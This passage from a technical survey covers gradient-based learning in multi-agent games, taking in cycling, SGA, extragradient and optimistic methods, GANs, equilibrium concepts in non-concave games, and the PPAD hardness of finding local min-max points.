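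A zero-sum game is strongly monotone if each agent's loss is strongly convex in its own parameters, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. This condition is not enough in general-sum games. Two agents that share the loss $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12y^2 + 2xy$ each face a strongly convex problem, but the loss falls without limit when $x$ and $y$ move in opposite directions.

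Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, list another condition under which learning converges in markets. When one agent increases its action, the others must gain more from increasing theirs, as two shops considering a price rise might. Outside such special cases, they warn, learning agents can settle, cycle or behave chaotically. Neural networks rarely meet any of these conditions, because an agent's loss is usually not convex even in its own parameters.

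### Correcting the rotation

Agents can stop circling by descending $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ instead of their losses. In the $xy$ game this leads straight to the equilibrium. But $\|\xi\|$ is also zero at points where the losses are as high as possible. If two agents share the loss $-(x^2+y^2)$, descent on $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ leads to the origin, the worst point for both. An earlier method, consensus optimisation, adds this direction to $\xi$ and can also converge to such points.

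*Symplectic gradient adjustment* (SGA), the method of Letcher and colleagues, uses only the antisymmetric part. The agents follow

$$\xi + \lambda A^\top \xi$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In a potential game $A$ is zero and SGA is plain gradient descent. In the $xy$ game $A^\top\xi = (x, y)$, which points directly away from the equilibrium. Training subtracts it, so the agents move inwards as they turn, and each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ this is 0.82.

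Letcher and colleagues prove that SGA converges to any *stable fixed point*, provided the agents start close enough to it and both $\lambda$ and the step size are small enough. A stable fixed point is one where $\xi$ is zero, $J$ is invertible and $S$ has no negative eigenvalues. The theorem doesn't cover training that starts far from such a point.

A stable fixed point is not always a Nash equilibrium, even a local one. Suppose the first agent controls $x$ and has loss $x^3 + xy$, while the second controls $y$ and has loss $-xy$. The origin is stable, but the first agent could lower its loss by making $x$ slightly negative while $y$ stays at 0.

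The sign of $\lambda$ also matters. Suppose the losses are $-0.05x^2 - xy$ and $-0.05y^2 + xy$. The origin maximizes each agent's loss over its own parameter, and plain training moves away from it, but SGA with a small step size and $\lambda$ moderately above 0.1 converges to it. Letcher and colleagues therefore choose the sign at each step by testing whether the nearby fixed point looks stable. This stops SGA from converging to the origin in this example, but the test is also local.

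SGA needs two extra derivative calculations per step, which take about as much computation as two more passes through the networks. Each agent's update also needs information about the others' losses. Letcher points out that the method is not based on any individual agent's point of view and can make agents act unselfishly. Like AgA, it therefore suits agents trained by a single developer better than agents with separate owners.

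### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient, which G. M. Korpelevich introduced in 1976, needs no second derivatives. Each agent takes a trial step, measures its gradient at the trial point, then goes back and uses that gradient for the real step. In the $xy$ game the trial point is $(x-\eta y,\ y+\eta x)$, so the real step is

$$x' = x - \eta(y + \eta x), \qquad y' = y + \eta(x - \eta y)$$

The squared distance changes by the factor

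$$(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$$

This is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The inward terms $-\eta^2x$ and $-\eta^2y$ equal SGA's correction with $\lambda = \eta$.

The optimistic gradient method gets a similar effect from one gradient per step. Each agent remembers its previous gradient and assumes that the latest change will repeat itself:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - 2\eta\,\xi(z_t) + \eta\,\xi(z_{t-1})$$

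An agent can do this using only its own gradients, without knowing what the others want.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain that both methods work because they approximate the proximal point method, in which agents use the gradient at the point where the step will end. In the $xy$ game, each step of that method divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, the same factor by which plain training multiplies it. Running the proximal point method directly usually takes too much computation, because finding the end point means solving a set of equations at every step.

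The methods compare as follows in the $xy$ game, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting distance of 1.

| Method | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradient | no lasting change | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.9899 in the long run | 0.61 |
| Proximal point | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
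| SGA with λ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.00005 |

SGA is ahead because its $\lambda$ is large. Extragradient can also take much larger steps, and at $\eta = 0.7$ each step cuts the squared distance by a quarter.

Mokhtari and colleagues prove that extragradient and the optimistic method approach the equilibrium at a steady percentage rate in zero-sum games where the payoff is $x^\top By$ with an invertible matrix $B$, or where each agent's loss is strongly convex in its own parameters. For smooth zero-sum games with ordinary convexity, *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves a slower rate, with the error of the averaged parameters shrinking in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. None of these theorems covers two deep networks with non-convex losses, and hardness results for local equilibria limit how far anyone can extend them.

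### Generative adversarial networks

Cycling became a practical concern with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, an image generator competes against a detector called the discriminator.

A very simple GAN is equivalent to the $xy$ game. Suppose every real data point is the number $v$, the generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives an input $s$ the score $ws$. The discriminator adjusts $w$ to increase the real score minus the generated score, $w(v-\theta)$, and the generator adjusts $\theta$ to decrease it. Setting $x = v-\theta$ and $y = w$ gives the generator the loss $xy$ and the discriminator the loss $-xy$.

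If the output is too low, the discriminator learns to rate higher numbers as more real, and the generator raises its output. When the output reaches $v$, the discriminator still rates higher numbers as more real, so the generator overshoots. Similarly, an image generator can produce one kind of picture until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switch to another. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) connects the outward spiral to this switching and to *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the data. The spiral can occur even when the step size shrinks to zero.

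Averaging the parameters over time can fix the cycling in convex problems, because the average of the points on a loop lies near its centre. The same work explains that this argument fails without convexity. For example, averaging the parameters of two good generators may give a generator that produces nothing recognisable.

Researchers applied the optimistic method to GANs for this reason. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that plain gradient descent diverges on the many-parameter version of the $xy$ game, while the optimistic method's final parameters end up near an equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this result by proving that the optimistic method converges exponentially fast with a fixed step size when the payoff matrix is square and invertible.

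Letcher and colleagues tested SGA on small GANs. When the data formed 16 separate clusters in the plane, plain simultaneous training failed completely, while SGA quickly learned to cover the clusters. When the data formed a single cloud in 75 dimensions, a standard GAN learned the right spread in only one direction, while SGA got nearly all of them approximately right. SGA also worked over a much wider range of step sizes than the optimistic method on simple two- and four-player games. These experiments show that rotation was a cause of failure, at least in small GANs. They are weaker evidence about large image generators, whose losses are far from convex and whose loss values are a poor guide to picture quality.

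### Which mixed equilibria agents can learn

Many games, such as matching pennies, have equilibria that require players to randomise. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) ask which of these equilibria independent learners can reach. Each agent knows its own utility but not the other agents' utilities or how they learn. In each round, it calculates a *smoothed best response*, the strategy that maximises its utility minus a penalty for being too predictable. It then moves its current strategy a small fraction of the way towards that response.

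An agent's expected utility is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of the derivative matrix are zero and the eigenvalues add up to zero. If the dynamics pull inward in one direction, they must therefore push outward in another. The most stable behaviour around a mixed equilibrium is pure rotation, with all the eigenvalues imaginary. So and Ma call an equilibrium *uniformly stable* if the eigenvalues stay imaginary however each agent rescales its own updates.

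If a mixed equilibrium is the game's only equilibrium and the whole region around it is uniformly stable, agents that start nearby can get arbitrarily close to it with a small enough penalty and small enough steps. The error after $T$ rounds is of the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the equilibrium itself isn't uniformly stable, some choices of penalty make it unreachable. Researchers So and Ma suspect that almost all choices make it unreachable, but they haven't proved it.

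Matching pennies passes the test, but a game in which both agents receive $xy$ fails because its eigenvalues at the origin are 1 and −1. Learners therefore leave the mixed equilibrium there, and they benefit from leaving because they each get 0 at the origin and 1 if they agree on $x = y = 1$. More generally, So and Ma prove that every mixed equilibrium in a uniformly stable region is *strategically Pareto optimal*, meaning that no nearby joint change would benefit every agent after removing from each agent's utility the part that agent cannot influence.

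That last condition ignores how each player's choices affect the other's payoff. For example, matching pennies could be changed so that a player who shows heads also adds 5 to the other's payoff, and one who shows tails subtracts 5 from it. Neither player can influence the bonus or penalty it receives, so the learning doesn't change. The agents can still learn to play heads and tails with equal probability, which gives both an average of 0, even though Row would get 6 and Column 4 if both always showed heads.

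### Language-model agents with different targets

Language-model agents increasingly take turns revising the same plan or piece of code. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, study a simplified case in which two agents edit one shared list of numbers. Agent W wants the list to equal $w^*$ and agent U wants it to equal $u^*$. Each takes the other's latest version, $v$, and moves it one gradient step towards its own target:

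$$\text{W: } v \to v + \eta S_W(w^* - v), \qquad \text{U: } v \to v + \eta S_U(u^* - v)$$

The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$ come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly it corrects errors in each direction.

With suitable step sizes this process doesn't cycle. For small steps it settles near the point $v$ where the two corrections cancel:

$$S_W(v - w^*) + S_U(v - u^*) = 0$$

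This is also the point that minimises the sum of the two agents' squared errors, weighted by $S_W$ and $S_U$. Suppose the list is a single number, W's target is 0 with strength 3, and U's target is 10 with strength 1. They settle at 2.5, which is 2.5 from W's target and 7.5 from U's. The agents in effect optimise a weighted sum, but the weights come from the examples in their prompts, and nobody chose them as a fair compromise.

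Cosentino and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers to produce gradient steps and confirmed the predicted errors. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, the errors grew with the angle between the two targets. The results also cover less balanced cases, in which an agent that knows the other's target and data can sometimes reach its own goal and leave the other with a lasting error. If one agent instead adjusts its target every turn to help the other, the other can reach its own goal directly.

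The theory assumes linear regression and agents that take gradient-like steps. Cosentino and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, but gave it the gradient formula and the exact numbers, so it was mostly doing arithmetic. They acknowledge that the results don't directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended writing or programming.

### Would better optimisers be enough?

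In zero-sum games with convex losses, circling is largely a fault in the optimiser, and researchers already know several ways to fix it. Each agent gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, and its equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least that payoff against any opponent, so it matters little which equilibrium an algorithm converges to. A GAN's developer also controls both networks and can apply whatever correction works.

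The objection is much weaker when the agents' interests partly agree. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential function and no rotation, so plain gradient play goes directly to mutual defection, and a faster optimiser gets there sooner. Cosentino and colleagues' agents also converge without trouble to an outcome that neither agent's objective favours.

Matching pennies with the side effect has the same gradients as ordinary matching pennies at every point, and so the same derivatives of those gradients. SGA, extragradient and the optimistic method use nothing else, so they follow the same path in both games. In the ordinary game, playing heads and tails equally often gives each player the best payoff they can guarantee. In the game with the side effect, it gives Row 6 less and Column 4 less than if both showed heads, and no method that uses only these gradients can detect that loss, however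 it is improved.

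## What counts as a solution

Whether a training method has failed depends on what it was meant to find. A single learner aims for a low loss, and a local minimum is usually good enough. Game theory offers several solution concepts for a group of learners, but economists mostly developed them for agents with concave utilities. In *Non-Concave Games*, Daskalakis (2022) argues that this assumption is too restrictive and asks which equilibria exist without it and whether anyone can compute them. The essay appears in *One Hundred Years of Game Theory* (2026), a volume from a Nobel symposium.

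In his 2023 talk, Daskalakis said that any target must be *meaningful* and *practically attainable*. To be meaningful, it must at least exist in every game, and agents must be able to verify it with the information they have about their own losses. To be practically attainable, it must be efficiently reachable by gradient descent or a similarly light method. The two conditions for being meaningful are only a minimum, because a target can meet both and still leave an agent with its worst possible payoff.

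### A game without a pure equilibrium

Two players each choose a number between −1 and 1. Player 2 then pays player 1 the squared distance between the numbers:

$$u_1(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2, \qquad u_2(x_1,x_2) = -(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Suppose two players each choose a number. Player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart, and player 2 wants them to be close. This game has no *pure* Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium where each player plays a single strategy with certainty. If the numbers are equal, player 1 gains by moving away, and if they differ, player 2 gains by matching player 1's number.

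Rosen's theorem on concave games, like an earlier theorem Gérard Debreu proved in 1952, guarantees a pure equilibrium when its conditions hold. In this game, only player 1's utility violates the conditions, because it is convex in $x_1$.

Player 2's best response is always $x_2 = x_1$. Player 1's best response is −1 if $x_2$ is positive and 1 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2 = 0$, −1 and 1 are equally good for player 1 and everything between them is worse. The two players' choices could be best responses to each other only at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, but player 1's best response jumps from −1 to 1 or back as $x_2$ passes through zero and is never 0, so no such pair of choices exists.

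Concavity rules out such jumps. A concave function can't dip between two of its highest points, so if two strategies are both best responses, every strategy between them is too. Each agent's best responses then form a convex set, and Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem ensures that some joint strategy is a best response to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Neural networks don't have this property. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. If an agent does best by leaving the input unchanged, the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are both perfect, but the setting halfway between them, $(0, 0)$, turns every input into zero. Large networks have many such pairs, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. A pure equilibrium may still exist, as it does for the one-parameter networks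 that play matching pennies.

### Mixed Nash equilibria

Randomising fills the gap that player 1's best response jumps over. In a *mixed* Nash equilibrium, each agent $i$ draws its strategy independently from a distribution $p_i$, and no agent can raise its average utility by switching to any other strategy $x_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[u_i(x)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[u_i(x_i', x_{-i})\big]$$

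An agent's average utility is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its strategies, and therefore concave in them, even if the underlying utility is not concave. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the utilities are continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded.

In the distance game, player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 always chooses 0. Against this mixture, player 2's average payment at any $x_2$ is

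$$\tfrac12(1-x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(1+x_2)^2 = 1 + x_2^2$$

which is lowest at $x_2 = 0$. Player 1 gets $x_1^2$ against a player who stays at 0, so neither end can be improved on. Player 1 receives 1 on average, and each player can guarantee that result whatever the other does.

This is also the game's only mixed equilibrium. Player 2 minimizes its expected loss by choosing the average of player 1's choices. If that average were positive, player 1 would always choose −1, making the average negative, which is a contradiction. A negative average leads to a similar contradiction, so the average must be 0. Player 1's only best responses to 0 are −1 and 1.

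A developer could put a mixed strategy over networks into practice by training several and picking one at random for each round. But some equilibria need infinitely many. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* gives an example from Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook, in which two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and one pays the other

$$\sum_{k\ge 1} \frac{(x^k - m_k)(y^k - m_k)}{2^k}$$

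Let $m_k = 1/(k+1)$, the average of the $k$-th power of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To leave the opponent nothing to exploit, a player must match all of these averages at once, and only the uniform distribution does. The payoff is smooth, so smoothness doesn't guarantee an optimal strategy that uses only finitely many actions.

Rounding every strategy to a fine grid gives an approximate equilibrium with finitely many strategies. But for a network with a thousand parameters and ten values for each, the grid contains $10^{1000}$ networks.

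Mixed equilibria are also hard to attain, even in games with a few actions. Brandt and Tardos, in *Computer Science*, describe impossibility results by Christos Papadimitriou for a set of games too large to dismiss as rare exceptions. In these games, no learning process is guaranteed to converge to even an approximate Nash equilibrium. Brandt and Tardos conclude that this removes a common reason for treating Nash equilibrium as the default solution.

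### Guess the larger number

Glicksberg's theorem requires bounded strategy sets. Without that condition, even mixed equilibria can fail to exist. MIT's lectures illustrate this with a game in which two players each name a number and whoever names the larger one wins a point from the other.

Suppose the players name whole numbers at random, by any method they like. For each player there is some $N$ so large that the opponent exceeds it at most 1% of the time. A player who always named $N+1$ would win at least 99% of rounds and earn at least 0.98 on average. The players' payoffs add up to zero, so at least one of them is earning 0 or less and could gain at least 0.98 by switching to this strategy. The game therefore doesn't have even a rough approximate equilibrium.

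Network parameters have no natural upper limit, but a developer can impose one to meet Glicksberg's condition. In a game where each player tries to name the larger number, a cap of a million leads both to name a million. An equilibrium then exists, but its value depends on the cap.

According to MIT's lectures, Hanneke, Livni and Moran proved in 2021 that a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs are all 1 or −1 has approximate Nash equilibria, with an error as small as one likes, unless it contains a copy of guess the larger number. A game contains a copy if restricting each player to some of their strategies leaves exactly guess the larger number. Daskalakis and Noah Golowich extended the result to payoffs of any size, where games that nearly match a rescaled copy can also lack such equilibria.

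### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Agents in a mixed equilibrium randomise separately, but a shared signal can serve them better. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow junction with these payoffs:

| | Column: stop | Column: go |
|---|---|---|
| Row: stop | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Row: go | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each driver stops with probability one half, neither can gain by changing, and each averages 2.5. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three collision-free cells with equal probability and privately tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to go knows the other will stop, so going yields 5 and stopping would yield 4. A driver told to stop knows the other is equally likely to stop or go, so stopping and going both average 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages about 3.33.

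This is a *correlated equilibrium*. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\sigma$ over everybody's strategies such that, for every agent $i$ and every rule $\phi$ that replaces a recommended strategy with another,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(\phi(x_i), x_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* drops most of these alternatives. An agent must decide before hearing its recommendation, and its only alternative to obeying is to commit to one fixed strategy $x_i'$:

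$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x_i', x_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

If $\sigma$ is the record of many rounds of play, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no agent has positive external regret. This makes coarse correlated equilibrium a natural target for learning algorithms.

The weaker condition allows players to take actions that are always worse than an alternative. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés and 0 otherwise. A mediator flips a coin and sends both to the same café, but whenever the coin picks the left café, the mediator also tells the first friend to throw away 0.1. The first friend averages 0.95 by obeying and at most 0.5 by committing to one café in advance. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though throwing away 0.1 is always worse than keeping it. It is not a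 correlated equilibrium, because the first friend would gain by going to the left café when told to and keeping the 0.1.

Every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so all three exist under Glicksberg's conditions. None exists in guess the larger number, because an agent can gain by switching to the fixed strategy of always naming $N+1$, which violates even the coarse condition. In two-player zero-sum games, each agent's marginal distribution in a coarse correlated equilibrium is a mixed Nash strategy. The distance game therefore has the same single solution under all three definitions, and Karlin's game still needs infinitely many strategies.

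Correlation helps much more with attainability, provided that utilities are concave. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) notes that simple methods such as online gradient descent then lead to coarse correlated equilibria. Efficient methods for finding full correlated equilibria exist for many games with finitely many actions. For concave games in general, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes recent methods that run in polynomial time for any fixed error, and studies how the difficulty grows as the allowed error shrinks.

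Without concavity, these advantages disappear. In a game with one agent, both kinds of correlated equilibrium put weight only on strategies that maximise that agent's utility. An efficient method for finding these equilibria would therefore solve any non-concave maximisation problem. Non-concave maximisation is NP-hard in general, so researchers expect that no such method exists.

### Φ-equilibria

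Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ only in which changes of strategy an agent may consider. Amy Greenwald and Amir Jafari generalised them in 2003 by letting the designer choose a set $\Phi_i$ of permitted changes for each agent. A joint distribution $\sigma$ is a *Φ-equilibrium* if, for every agent $i$ and every $\phi$ in $\Phi_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(\phi(x_i), x_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

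The solution is a correlated equilibrium if $\Phi_i$ contains every function from strategies to strategies, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if $\Phi_i$ contains only the constant functions, which ignore the recommendation. A larger $\Phi_i$ gives a stronger guarantee.

A small $\Phi$ can be enough if the designer knows the game. In the distance game, suppose player 1 can consider only "move to 1" and "move to −1", and player 2 can consider only "move to 0". Player 1's expected payoffs from its two moves average $1 + \mathbb{E}[x_2^2]$, so in equilibrium player 1 must already get at least 1. Player 2's expected loss from moving to 0 is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]$, which is at most 1, so player 1 can't get more than 1. With these three permitted changes, every Φ-equilibrium therefore gives player 1 exactly 1, the same as the mixed equilibrium.

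The guarantee covers only the chosen set of changes. The fixed pair $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ passes all three tests, although player 2 could cut its payment from 1 to 0 by switching to $x_2 = 1$. Someone who didn't understand the game might also have chosen three useless changes, such as small nudges.

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* proves that when $\Phi$ is finite, agents can efficiently learn an approximate Φ-equilibrium with any positive error, even without concave utilities. Each agent can also check its own equilibrium condition by applying every permitted change to the record of play. But the computation in each round grows with the number of changes, so the designer can't simply include every point of a fine grid.

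Other choices of $\Phi$ fall between the constant functions and all functions. In a *proximal correlated equilibrium*, for example, each permitted change moves the recommended strategy to a nearby point that lowers some chosen function. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that these equilibria can still give positive probability to strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. A full correlated equilibrium never gives such a strategy positive probability, because the agent would replace it whenever the mediator recommended it.

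### Local Nash equilibria

Deep learning succeeded with one learner by settling for local minima, so an obvious idea is to settle for local equilibria. A joint strategy $x$ is a *strict local Nash equilibrium* if each agent has some distance $\delta > 0$ such that

$$u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \le u_i(x) \quad\text{for every } x_i' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x_i$$

The distance game doesn't have one of these either, because the improving moves in the earlier argument can be arbitrarily small. Checking whether a point qualifies is also hard. In 1987, Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi showed that deciding whether a given point is a local maximum is NP-hard, even for quadratic functions.

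The first-order version looks only at slopes. A joint strategy is a *first-order local Nash equilibrium* if every agent satisfies

$$x_i = \Pi_i\big(x_i + \nabla_{x_i}u_i(x)\big)$$

where $\Pi_i$ moves any point outside the agent's strategy set to the nearest point inside. In the interior of the set, this means that the gradient is zero. On the boundary, it means that the gradient is zero or points straight out of the set. These are exactly the points where training by gradient steps stands still.

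First-order local equilibria exist whenever the strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex and the gradients are continuous. Under these conditions, one round of projected gradient steps is a continuous map from the set of joint strategies into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some joint strategy maps to itself, and that strategy is a first-order local equilibrium. Each agent can check its own equilibrium condition from its own gradient. Daskalakis therefore counts this solution concept as universal and verifiable.

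In the distance game, however, the target is poor. Both players' slopes are $2(x_1 - x_2)$, so exactly the points with $x_1 = x_2$ qualify. Player 1 gets 0 at all of them, its lowest possible payoff, and would gain from even a tiny move in almost any direction. The mixed equilibrium would give player 1 an average of 1.

Gradient training can end at these points. Suppose training starts at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$ with $\eta = 0.1$. Both players move right by 0.06 per step, player 1 to get away and player 2 to catch up, so the gap between them stays at 0.3. On the ninth step player 1 reaches the edge at 1. The gap then shrinks by 20% per step until both are at 1. Player 1's gradient is zero there, even though it could get a payoff of 4 by jumping to −1.

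A lone learner could also satisfy the first-order condition at its worst point, but descent lowers its loss at every step and would normally move it away from there. Player 1 lacks this protection because its payoff also depends on player 2's steps.

Daskalakis's *Equilibrium Computation and Machine Learning* defines an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-local equilibrium of a zero-sum game as a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. If gradients change no faster than $L$, such points exist whenever $\delta \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$. In the distance game, $L$ is 2, and when both players are at the same position, player 1 can gain $\delta^2$ by moving a distance $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the existence condition requires $\varepsilon \ge 0.01$, so a local equilibrium can leave player 1 a gain of 0.01 nearby and up to 4 further away.

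First-order local equilibria always exist and are easy to check, but there is probably no efficient general method for finding them, even in two-player zero-sum games. A Φ-equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint strategies, is easier to find if $\Phi$ is limited to suitable small changes, such as moving slightly towards a fixed strategy. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* shows that agents can efficiently reach such an equilibrium with an error of about $\delta^2L/2$, where $\delta$ is the longest permitted move. In the distance game this error is exactly $\delta^2$, so the points where player 1 gets nothing still pass the test.

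### Leader and follower

All the definitions so far treat the agents as choosing at the same time. In a *Stackelberg* solution, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one agent commits first and the other responds. The leader, agent 1, solves

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\; u_1(x_1, x_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_2 \in \arg\max_{x_2'}\, u_2(x_1, x_2')$$

The constraint requires the follower's strategy to be a best response to the leader's. Researchers extended the idea to dynamic games, which unfold over time, some decades later. In *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, Başar (2026) counts a 1973 paper by Marwan Simaan and José Cruz on the Stackelberg strategy as one of three papers that started the modern study of nonzero-sum dynamic games.

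The result of the distance game depends on who moves first. If player 1 commits to a number first, player 2 matches it and player 1 receives 0. If player 2 commits first, the best choice is 0, and player 1 picks either end of the range and receives 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of moves makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game that meets the conditions of Rosen's theorem. The order also makes no difference in the distance game if player 1 may commit to a coin flip between the two ends.

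In bargaining, committing first is an advantage. If a seller who values an item at 60 makes a final offer of 99 to a buyer who values it at 100, the buyer does better by accepting, and the seller gets 39 of the 40 in total gains. A Stackelberg solution determines how the gains are divided, but only because someone has already chosen which player commits first.

With continuous utilities and closed, bounded strategy sets, a solution exists as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Verifying a solution takes more information than Daskalakis's demand allows, because the leader must know the follower's utility and find the follower's best response among all its strategies. This solution concept suits a GAN better than a negotiation, because one developer owns both networks and wants a generator that does well against the strongest discriminator. The generator is therefore the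 natural leader.

Finding the follower's best response is generally intractable if the follower is a neural network, so researchers have proposed local versions. Oren Mangoubi and Nisheeth Vishnoi's *greedy adversarial equilibrium*, for example, limits the follower to changes it can reach by steadily improving. It applies only to two-player zero-sum games, and algorithms that use second derivatives can find it efficiently when the parameters are unrestricted.

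### The candidates compared

The table below covers games where utilities are smooth but not necessarily concave, and strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex. "Own global search" means that an agent can check the condition only by finding its best alternative among all its strategies, which is NP-hard in general.

| Solution | Does it always exist? | Can agents check it? | What does it guarantee? | Is an efficient method known? |
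|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | No | Own global search | No agent gains by changing its strategy alone | No |
| Mixed Nash | Yes, but it may need infinitely many strategies | Own global search | The same, on average | No |
| Correlated | Yes, with the same problem | Own global search | No agent gains from any rule for changing its recommendation | No; for concave utilities, yes at any fixed error |
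| Coarse correlated | Yes, with the same problem | Own global search | No agent gains by committing to one fixed strategy | No; for concave utilities, yes |
| Φ-equilibrium, finite Φ | Yes | Yes, by trying each permitted change | No agent gains from a change in Φ | Yes, for any positive error |
| Φ-equilibrium, suitable small changes | Yes | Approximately, from its own gradients | Gains from the permitted small changes are at most about δ²L/2 | Yes, at that error |
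| Strict local Nash | No | No, NP-hard in general | No agent gains by a small change of its own | No |
| First-order local Nash | Yes | Yes, from its own gradient | No agent's gradient shows an improvement | No |
| Stackelberg | Yes, if ties favour the leader | Only if the leader knows the follower's utility | The leader does as well as the follower's best response allows | No; yes for some local versions |

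## Why local equilibria are hard to compute

Extragradient and related methods find equilibria in convex zero-sum games. Smooth games in general are harder, even when the aim is only to find a first-order local equilibrium, a point where no agent's own gradient indicates an improvement. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that any optimiser that finds such points in every smooth game must be extremely slow on some games, even with only two players and exactly opposed goals. The theorem is about the problem itself, so it also applies to algorithms not yet invented.

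### The 2021 theorem

One player chooses $x$ to make a function $f(x,y)$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The function stays between $-B$ and $B$, and its gradient has norm at most $G$ and Lipschitz constant at most $L$. An algorithm must return a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. The difficulty of finding such a point depends on $\delta$.

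| Longest move δ | One learner | Two opposed players |
|---|---|---|
| Below ε/G | Every point qualifies | Every point qualifies |
| Below √(2ε/L) | Gradient descent takes about BL/ε steps | A solution exists but is hard to find |
| The whole strategy set | A solution exists but is NP-hard to find | A solution may not exist, and finding out is NP-hard |

The theorem is about the middle row. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, a solution exists for every $\delta$ below about 0.14, and the hardness proof applies when $\delta$ is at least 0.1.

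The first of the theorem's two parts covers algorithms that can query only the value and gradient of $f$ at points they choose, as gradient-based training does. On some games, any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the number of parameters $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $L$ and $G$. This part does not depend on any unproved assumption.

In the second part, the algorithm may also read the program that computes $f$, as a developer can read a network's code. The problem is then *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is in the class PPAD and is as hard as any problem in that class.

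### The class PPAD

Researchers don't expect a problem that always has a solution to be NP-hard, so they classify such problems by the reason a solution exists. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for problems whose solutions exist because a line with a beginning must also have an end.

A building has $2^n$ rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit. Two short programs give the next room and the previous room for any room you name. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance, and you have to find another room that lacks one or the other. Walking from room to room always leads to one, because there are finitely many rooms and you can never re-enter a room you have left. But with $n = 300$ there are more rooms than atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every building.

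A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it efficiently into this search. Two other PPAD-complete problems are finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map, which Brouwer's theorem guarantees, and finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a finite general-sum game. A fast algorithm for any of these would give fast algorithms for all of them.

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms, but some of the evidence that they do comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions. In one of them, from 2022, Nir Bitansky and colleagues assumed that noisy linear equations are hard to solve and that a long chain of squarings has no shortcut.

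### Progress with one player and with two

If a single learner's loss can't go below 0, is now 0.3 and drops by at least 0.01 per step, then at most 30 steps remain, and the learner can never return to an earlier point because the loss there was higher.

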